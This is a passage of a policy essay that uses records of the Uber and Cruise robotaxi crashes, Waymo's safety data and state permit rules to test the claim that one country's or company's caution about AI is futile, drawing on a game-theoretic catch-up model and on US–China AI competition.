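Uber had also weakened the other protections. It switched off Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

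In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The safety driver in Tempe was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had cameras trained on its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Its checks over about ten months caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's recordings.

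The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk management and weak driver supervision as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It also blamed the Arizona Department of Transportation for insufficient oversight.

### What Arizona knew, and whether a permit would have helped

Uber filed nothing with Arizona before or during its Tempe tests because the state asked for nothing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state had collected no safety information from any developer. A representative of the state's oversight committee, which met only twice, told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making testing much safer.

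Ducey's second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies whose cars had nobody inside, so it would not have covered Uber's tests either. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for a permit with a plan for handling inattentive safety drivers, and that experts review each application before the state approves it. When the board adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test as Uber had.

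It is less clear that a permit would have prevented the crash. San Francisco was one of Uber's five test locations at the time, so the company had already passed California's review. California required companies to use trained, attentive safety drivers and to report crashes. A company could promise to meet these requirements and still fail to check the recordings of its drivers.

Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance came closer to addressing the actual problem. A company that wanted to test above 25 miles an hour had to put a second person in the front seat or give a lone safety driver extra training. State officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced this guidance. Pennsylvania had no such guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, so it offered no more protection than Arizona then. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied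 whether state rules made testing safer.

### What became of Uber's program

Uber stopped all testing on public roads on March 19, the day after the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's tests a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing nine months after the crash, on December 20, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices. The cars carried two people and went no faster than 25 miles an hour. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and had removed the one-second delay.

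In a simulation of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, so Uber had corrected the fault within six months. Its cars had already driven that test route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber was not using this experience, so more miles in a permissive state did not help it correct the fault sooner.

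Uber was still testing only on the Pittsburgh loop in November 2019. It agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, 33 months after the crash. The unit was expensive to run, so the crash may not have been the only reason for the sale.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. She had started to cross against the signal, but police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

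Exponent, an engineering firm, examined the causes as part of an inquiry into Cruise's conduct. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions. This car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map caused it to move anyway. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. California and Arizona both require driverless cars to be able to reach a state of minimal risk, but this car's attempt to do so may have made the woman's injuries worse.

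Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before the night of the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with officials afterward, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. An engineer posted news of the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV later that morning.

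Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those three meetings. Employees said they had planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and answer any questions, but that a poor internet connection interrupted the video. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage the agency saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video Cruise had played. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

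Cruise's first two written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Only the third, a month after the crash, included it. Meanwhile, company leaders tried to correct news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. They showed reporters a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

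Cruise's own later admission also weakens the firm's conclusion. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence the agency's investigation.

### The suspension and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits 22 days after the crash, on October 24. Its reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could apply to return once it had corrected both problems, but the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit on the suspension. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the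 Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

Within days, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in every state, including states that had not ordered it to. Much of its senior leadership left in December, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition.

### Months lost to crashes and to permits

| | Uber in Tempe | Cruise in San Francisco |
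|---|---|---|
| State approval before the crash | None needed | Permits from the DMV and CPUC |
| Stage | Testing with a safety driver | Deployment |
| Days until the state suspended the company | 8 | 22 |
| Interruption | 9 months without road tests | Driverless service never resumed |
| Time until the owner gave up the program | About 33 months | About 14 months |

A state does not need a permit system to stop a company. Arizona had none, and it suspended Uber faster than California suspended Cruise. California took longer at least partly because Cruise had not told it everything. The permit did give California clear legal grounds to act and a set of conditions for Cruise's return.

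After the DMV's approval in 2021, Cruise waited 8 months for the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides, and Waymo waited 22 months. The CPUC took about seven months to review Waymo's 2026 expansion. A single review can therefore take about as long as Uber's pause in testing. Cruise lost time both to its review and to a crash that the permits did not prevent. It lost more time to the crash, because its service never resumed.

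If a serious crash sets a program back five years, an eight-month review saves time on average only if it cuts the chance of such a crash by more than 13 percentage points. In January 2019, 62 companies held California permits for testing with a driver. If about two companies in 60 ever have a crash that serious, the average risk is only about 3%, so no review could cut it by 13 points. But most of those companies drove little. Among the handful that ran large fleets, two serious failures might mean a risk of one in three, and a good review could save time.

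The Tempe and Cruise crashes offer little support for the argument, also made by advocates of oversight, that one company's crash delays its competitors. Waymo was giving selected riders driverless trips around Phoenix by the summer of 2019, little more than a year after the Tempe crash. In California, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles five months after the Cruise crash, and its review took only 42 days. The crashes may still have made investors more cautious about other developers, which approval dates would not show.

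Months of delay are also an incomplete measure, because states review test programs mainly to protect people on the street. An eight-month delay is worth it if it prevents a death.

### How many miles it takes to show safety

Road deaths are too rare for early crash data to have shown that Arizona's rules made testing more dangerous or that California's made it safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018, and at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

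If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, researchers need enough miles to make that chance no more than 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or about 430 million miles with one death. By October 2018, Waymo had driven only about 10 million autonomous miles, most of them with a safety driver. Human drivers would average about 0.11 deaths over that distance.

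If Arizona's 600 or so test cars each drove 20,000 miles a year, they would cover 12 million miles together. At the death rate of human drivers, they would cause 0.13 deaths a year, or 0.26 if loose rules doubled the danger. The chance of a year without deaths would be 88 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second, so such a year would have given Arizona almost no evidence of whether loose rules had made the cars more dangerous.

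The death in Tempe is also hard to interpret statistically, because the result depends on which miles are counted. The 50,000 trips on the 11.2-mile loop where the crash happened come to at most 560,000 miles, over which human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths. Counting only those miles makes Uber look far more dangerous than a human driver, but a fair calculation would also include all of Uber's other driving. If it includes Waymo's 10 million miles too, there is about an 11 percent chance of at least one death even if every car was exactly as safe as a human driver. The evidence against Uber is still strong, because investigators found out how the crash happened.

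Comparing two states takes far more driving. Suppose AVs in one state cause 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles and strict rules in another cut that rate in half. A standard formula gives the miles needed in each state as

n ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates. The constant gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The answer is about 4.3 billion miles in each state, or 16 times what Waymo had driven in all its cities by June 2026. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them much sooner.

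### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. News coverage from August gave 220 million miles, probably from an older count. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, including people outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
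|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 90% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 100% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 95% |

Waymo plots 95 percent confidence intervals on its charts, and the crash counts give a good idea of their size. The company had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, so the true reduction is probably between 79 and 85 percent. It had 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, against an expected 58, which gives a wider interval of about 85 to 99 percent. Both calculations treat the human rate as exact.

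The figures for single cities are less certain. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a driver no safer than a human would also have had none about 15 percent of the time, so the 100 percent reduction could be due to chance.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation above, but that calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes rural roads and freeways.

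Waymo's researchers did the analysis, so its assumptions deserve scrutiny. They took the crash rate for human drivers from police records in the counties where Waymo operates and weighted it toward the streets its cars use most. They also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

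The comparison has other limits:

- It covers surface streets only, and the cities have no significant snow.
- It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- It pools several years of software, so a recent change for the worse could be hard to see.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.
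- Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 percent, however, and those do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. But anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the analysis, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

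Other evidence supports this. The IIHS study found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent relative to people driving the newest cars.

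Waymo's safety advantage appeared early. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the company's earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the 82 percent over 271.3 million miles. The two figures are not directly comparable because the mix of cities has changed, but the early one is further evidence against RAND's view that large safety gains require widespread deployment.

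### Whether Waymo was safer under strict rules

About 55 percent of Waymo's driverless miles were in California, the strictest of its four states. Comparing the states holds the company constant, but the streets still differ.

| | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.76 | 4.82 | 84% |
| Arizona, Texas and Georgia | 0.57 | 2.49 | 77% |

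Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in California but also did better there relative to human drivers, so supporters of strict rules and supporters of loose rules could each cite one of these figures. The largest and smallest reductions in injury crashes were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which are under the same state rules. This suggests that streets and local human driving account for most of the differences between cities. Texas's permit law took effect in September 2025, but companies did not need authorization under it until late May 2026, so most of the Texas miles were driven under permissive rules.

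The comparison may also miss part of the effect of strict rules. Waymo uses the same technology in every state where it operates, so an improvement it makes to satisfy California also protects people in Phoenix.

Waymo's behavior probably depends less on the rules than any other company's. It kept safety drivers in most of its Arizona cars for years after the state stopped requiring them. Strict rules should matter most for companies that would otherwise cut corners, as Uber did, and those companies have published far less data. A 2024 study by Chen and Shladover compared human Uber drivers, supervised AVs, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars within San Francisco. Because the city and the rules were the same for every company, the study can show differences between companies but not the effect of the rules.

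### Who has to report what

Much of the evidence about AV safety comes from strict jurisdictions, because they require companies to report. When the NTSB finished its Tempe investigation, only 16 companies had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety assessment, while 62 had a California testing permit. Those 62 had to report to the state both crashes and disengagements, which are times when the software or the safety driver ended automated driving.

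Disengagement counts can mislead when used to compare companies. A developer that wants a low count can program its software to keep driving in situations where a more cautious company would have the human take over, which makes the cautious company look worse. The counts are more useful to a company's own engineers.

Relying on California's data can also distort research. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. It counts incidents from many places but only the 23.4 million miles driven in California, so the true rate across those places is probably lower. The researchers caution that their figure is not directly comparable with the human crash rate.

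Since 2021, a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, has required companies to report AV crashes in every state, including minor ones that a human driver would never report to the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. The order gives researchers crash counts for Arizona and Texas that those states did not collect themselves. It also gave prosecutors a basis for the case against Cruise, which they could have brought even if the crash had happened in Phoenix.

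The order does not collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless a company publishes its miles or a state requires it to report them. Waymo publishes its miles by city. Tesla reported several crashes of its robotaxis, which had employees aboard, in the months after it began service in Austin in June 2025. But it asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of those crashes confidential, and it does not publish comparable mileage for the city. Nobody can therefore tell from the reports whether Tesla's cars are more or less dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers.

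The order also misses dangerous driving that causes no crash. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The district knew about the violations because its buses carried cameras. They do not appear in any crash rate, because no collision occurred. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running, but it had no power to require this, and the company declined. That December, Waymo recalled its software to correct the problem.

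## What the record shows about the claim that one-sided AI caution is futile

Crash records help a state or a company decide how careful to be with its own cars. The futility claim is instead about whether one party's caution changes anything while others go ahead. People usually make it about artificial intelligence (AI) in general, mostly with China in mind.

### The claim at its strongest

A Microsoft executive quoted in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Abiri, a law professor who opposes this reasoning, collects many examples of it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values." In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote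 that a safety order by President Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that whoever leads in AI first gains compounding advantages that others cannot overcome.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not fully do what people intend). Law professors Arbel and Tokson quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

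The strongest version of the claim is that dangerous systems will exist on about the same date whatever one party does, even if its rivals aren't reckless. A cautious party would therefore lose its lead, its industry and its say over how others use the technology, and get no protection in return. A company can reason the same way about its competitors, who would hire its staff and serve its customers if it stopped.

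The claim that one-sided caution is futile implies that it doesn't delay the technology. This differs from the complaint that caution has downsides, which assumes that rules do cause a delay and leaves people to argue about whether it is worthwhile.

### Five premises checked against driverless cars

One-sided caution can fail because the cautious party's own companies move elsewhere or because other companies take their place. In either case, caution is futile only if the cautious party remains as exposed to the danger as before.

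| Premise | AV record | Most relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| The activity moves elsewhere | Supported within one country, but not across borders | Uber and Kodiak; China's 2026 freeze |
| It goes as fast there | Supported, as long as some suitable place stays open | Waymo in Phoenix, Aurora in Texas |
| The rival's speed does not depend on the cautious party | Untested | No close case |
| The rival will not restrain itself | Contradicted | China's freezes of 2024 and 2026 |
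| The cautious party gains no safety | Contradicted, though keeping out good cars costs safety | New York, Waymo's own caution |

Uber sent its cars from San Francisco to Arizona by truck, and Kodiak tested in Texas until California lifted its ban on heavy driverless trucks. These moves were easy because a company that crosses a state line keeps its staff, its investors and most of its legal obligations. Chinese companies could not make a similar move when the mainland stopped issuing licenses in 2026, and their main plans abroad dated from before the freeze. A restriction in one state can also reduce activity in others instead of moving it there, as when California's freeway ban led Waymo to stop freeway rides nationwide.

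The record supports the claim that caution is futile when one state acts alone, because companies that moved to permissive states lost little time. California's truck ban did not stop Aurora from starting driverless freight in Texas, and Arizona may have saved Waymo no time if another permissive state would have served as well. But if every state had followed California's timetable, Waymo's driverless service might have started as much as four years later. This suggests that states acting together could have slowed deployment considerably.

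Almost all the evidence from AVs concerns relocation, in which a company runs the same software in another place. The argument about AI is usually that a different developer would take over, and the AV record has much less evidence on that. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise stopped its driverless cars, but nobody has shown that Waymo had relied on Cruise's technology. No leading AV developer has stopped its research while a close follower continued, so the record cannot show whether a follower slows down when it has nobody to copy.

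Governments, at least, did respond to one another. Pennsylvania tightened its guidance after the Tempe crash, and a few states copied California's early laws.

China's behavior is the clearest evidence against the premise that a rival will not restrain itself. Its regulators stopped issuing new AV licenses in 2024 and again in 2026. Baidu's shares fell 3.9 percent on news of the second freeze, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). China has since written a mandatory national safety standard, which The Straits Times links to a new United Nations regulation and a fatal 2025 crash of a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode.

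However, China acted in response to failures of Chinese cars on its own streets, and licensing resumed after about three months. The Microsoft executive claimed only that an American slowdown would not cause China to slow down. Driverless cars do not test that claim, because American restrictions on them were local and gave Beijing nothing to respond to.

A jurisdiction that restricts driverless cars gains some protection, because a car can hurt only people near it. No driverless taxi could injure anyone on New York's streets while the state kept them out. But Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, so New York probably lost safety overall. Caution protects people more when the developer is as careless as Uber was before the Tempe crash.

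Waymo's caution did not force it out of the industry. It kept safety drivers in most of its Arizona cars long after the state let it remove them, and by 2026 it had driven more driverless miles than any rival. Uber, which had cut its crews to run more cars, gave up its program. Alphabet's money may explain much of Waymo's success, and two companies are too few to establish a rule, but these cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a careful company only makes room for careless ones.

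### Gan's model of a leader that stops

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models the situation that the AV record lacks in *Agreements Have a Clock*. One country leads in AI, a second follows, and the leader can slow down or stop. Capability runs on an index from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances according to this equation:

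follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models become better at helping with research. The rest of the equation covers what the follower learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap, so its effect shrinks as the gap narrows and reaches zero when the follower catches up.

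A scale chosen for easy arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from the leader. The follower is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower still needs more than six months to cover the 60 points, because its monthly gain falls from 10 toward 2 as the gap shrinks. It closes about 41 points in the first six months and needs about six more for the rest. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the general formula for the catch-up time T is

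T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here u is 4 and δ is 8/60, so T is about 12 months. A follower that made all 10 points by itself would need only six.

Gan's main example gives the same answer. A leader that is six months ahead can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. But the 12 months are an input, not a discovery. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months as judgments in a worked example. Gan then chose δ and the speed of the follower's own research to reproduce a six-month lead and that catch-up time. The model's own contribution is the share of the follower's initial progress that must come from the leader for those two numbers to fit together, which is 81 percent. Nobody has measured that share, and the leader has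 less time if it is lower:

| Follower six months behind | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader | 12.0 |
| Gets 61 percent from the leader | 9.1 |
| Gets 41 percent from the leader | 7.6 |
| Gets nothing from the leader but keeps pace through its own research | 6.0 |
| Gets nothing from the leader and has equal computing power | 4.4 |

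This model assumes that the rival's speed depends on the cautious party, which the AV record leaves untested. But if the leader advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research, and both programs continue, the follower eventually overtakes it. In Gan's main example, the leader must put at least about 0.85 percent of its computing power into improving its models to stay ahead, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

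Gan also calculates the chance of a global catastrophe, using assumed levels of danger. The chance is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent.

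Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the top of the index, for example because it can then defend against the other's systems. If the follower's program remains dangerous until it also reaches the top, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, which is close to what one would expect if one-sided caution were futile. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's reaching the top would protect anyone from the follower's systems, and the model's answer to that question is an assumption.

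The timing of caution also matters. One rule in the model slows the leader whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling. This lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

### Which terms driverless cars could inform

The autonomous vehicle evidence is most useful for estimating how much a rule slows the leader. Gan sets the leader's speed directly, as if a government could choose it. But California's rules changed where Waymo and the truck developers drove more than how fast they progressed, so a rule in one place may restrain developers much less than regulators intend.

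Researchers could also estimate how quickly driverless technology spreads by tracing how soon Chinese companies matched each American advance. The dates available now are a poor substitute because they depend on permits as well as technology. For example, Baidu received permission for paid driverless rides in Wuhan 22 months after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. Driverless technology probably spreads more slowly than chatbot technology, because a developer can train a chatbot on a rival's answers but cannot easily obtain a rival's driving data.

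The record is least encouraging about restarting after a pause. In Gan's model, a paused leader resumes at full strength, with more computing power than before. Uber and Baidu came back only on a much smaller scale, and Cruise never came back. All three had stopped after failures that damaged trust, so a company that pauses by choice might recover more easily. But a pause can set a company back by more time than it officially lasts.

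Evidence from autonomous vehicles cannot help estimate the model's catastrophe probabilities or the value each country places on winning. Gan describes the national values and monitoring costs as illustrative, and the AI Futures Project's figures as judgments.

### How quickly AI knowledge leaks

Evidence from AI itself suggests that advances spread substantially between developers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leading developer that speeds up may also speed up its rivals. They also report that Anthropic found what it called industrial-scale copying by three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent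 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

Abiri similarly argues that governments which give up safety rules for speed accept lasting risks in exchange for an advantage of a few months. Abiri cites a public ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity.

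If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American ones, an American pause would slow them too, which weakens the claim that pausing alone is futile. But if they are only four months behind, the pause could last about eight months before they caught up, assuming the same ratio of diffusion to own research as in the 60-point example. DeepSeek also made its own efficiency advances, partly because export controls limited its access to chips, and such advances would continue during an American pause.

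The o1 case also suggests that a company's decision to release a model can matter as much as its decision to train one. A developer that kept a new method private would give its rivals less to copy, although it could not rule out theft. Similarly, halving the rate of diffusion in Gan's model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

Knowledge spreads faster in some industries than in others. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines as technologies in which countries have kept a lead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than a research paper. Driverless taxis fall somewhere between these technologies and published research, since a company needs cars, depots and detailed maps as well as software.

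### Whether China would restrain its AI developers

China has also held back its AI companies. Its 2023 rules for AI that generates text and images required a security assessment before public release, and Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited roughly six months for approval, according to Abiri. But the final rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Much of the review concerned political content, so it shows that Beijing will delay its companies for its own reasons, but not that it would do so to reduce the risks that worry American researchers.

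Others doubt that China is running the race that Americans describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They warn that an American sprint could provoke China into racing. The United States might then lose, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the winning system. They recommend that the United States take safety measures both alone and with others.

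Recent statements from Beijing give less support to the idea that China would follow an American example. In September 2026 Amodei, whose 2023 testimony had warned against an American pause, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with China's cooperation. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), in The News International, quoted Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Yet Beijing released its own updated AI risk framework at about the same time. *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, described the question as how to govern AI effectively, not whether to.

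American developers have mostly asked for restraint that would also bind their competitors. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies wanted Washington to help pace development. The White House science adviser later replied to the companies' warnings that they were free to stop if they thought their products dangerous, according to ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). The companies seem to accept a version of the futility claim when one company acts alone, but not when a government binds them all.

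A state may also have reasons to act whatever its rivals do. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even when the size of that risk is scientifically uncertain. No government has yet treated this duty as binding, but if governments accepted it, caution would no longer be one-sided.

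### Lessons that others draw from driverless cars

In the Washington Examiner, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer use driverless cars to argue against precaution in AI. They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after two federal AV bills failed in Congress. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but they believe earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have saved many lives. They see the same danger in more than 1,500 pending AI proposals, and they want Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

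The record on autonomous vehicles offers little support for the estimate of lives lost. Florida, Georgia and Nevada had all allowed driverless cars by 2019, but neither Waymo nor Zoox ran a public robotaxi service in any of them before 2025. Human drivers would have been expected to cause less than one death over the miles Waymo drove around Phoenix through September 2024. A federal law could have saved many lives in those years only if it had also made the technology ready and the fleets very large.

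The argument that caution fills an "invisible graveyard" also conflicts with the futility claim, which many of the same people make, because caution can cause those deaths only if it slows the technology down. Both can be true only if caution delays the benefits at home but not the dangers from abroad. That is impossible with robotaxis, since the same cars bring both the benefits and the dangers to a street. It is easier to imagine with AI, where a country could hold back its own developers and still face attacks by people using a foreign model.

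Liu Jin and two co-authors draw a different lesson in Caixin's *监管如何影响AI发展* ("How regulation affects AI development," 2026). They expect the next round of AI competition to favor whoever first builds an orderly system of trial and error that keeps basic risks under control. They also credit the large, fairly uniform home markets of the United States and China, and note that a European start-up may face more than 20 sets of rules. On this view, controlling basic risks is part of moving fast. China's experience in 2026 fits reasonably well, because the government stopped issuing new licenses, checked for problems and let the industry resume within months.

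Commentators have read China's freeze in opposite ways. AI Law Wiki's *China Freezes Robotaxi Licenses* (2026) takes it as a sign that even a permissive China has limits, although mainland cities had always required permits. Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the United States, where robotaxis kept running despite a series of crashes and mishaps. The Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese companies, says that robotaxis need public trust to grow and that riders react strongly when a car strands them. If so, a government that wants to win the market has its own reason to stop a failing service. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that China has cornered the robotaxi market and that the West may need a competitive strategy like the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That overstates China's lead, since Waymo has driven more driverless miles than Baidu.

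### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The futility claim is stronger for AI than for cars because a city can keep robotaxis off its streets by banning them, while a country that stops training AI models is still affected by foreign ones. People can use an AI model over the internet from almost anywhere, and once a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall them.

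AI developers elsewhere also build on the leader's ideas, so a halt by the leader should slow its followers more in AI than in driving. Moving is harder in AI as well. Uber could truck its cars from San Francisco to Arizona, but an AI developer needs data centers that cost billions of dollars and use enormous amounts of power. Anthropic warned in 2025 that energy shortages might force American developers overseas, but such a move would take far longer than Uber's.

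Arizona's rules put only people on Arizona's roads at risk, and the crash in Tempe killed one person. Abiri worries that advanced models could help small groups make biological weapons, and that harm would not stop at a border. One country's caution would give it little protection against such an attack, which again supports the claim that one-sided caution is futile. But a danger to everyone also gives the rival a selfish reason for restraint, and it makes even a short delay in developing the most advanced models more valuable.

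Countries would also lose the chance to learn from one another's mistakes if an AI failure caused a global catastrophe, because it would harm the countries that waited too. With autonomous vehicles, Pennsylvania could study the crash in Tempe, and California could watch trucks in Texas before it wrote its own rules.

Some harms from AI would be mainly domestic. Robert Wright, who wrote the Nonzero article, worries that rapid AI progress could destabilize American society through unemployment and political manipulation while China looks on. A country that goes slowly protects itself from such harms, much as a city does when it keeps out an unsafe robotaxi.

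The claim that one-sided caution is futile is more persuasive for AI companies than it was for Waymo, because AI has several leading developers. Waymo accounts for most American driverless miles, so its caution kept the American frontier cautious. Arbel and Tokson describe the leading AI developers as trading places in the rankings every month, so if one company stopped, others would remain at nearly the same level. The claim is less persuasive for governments. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover the two leading powers.

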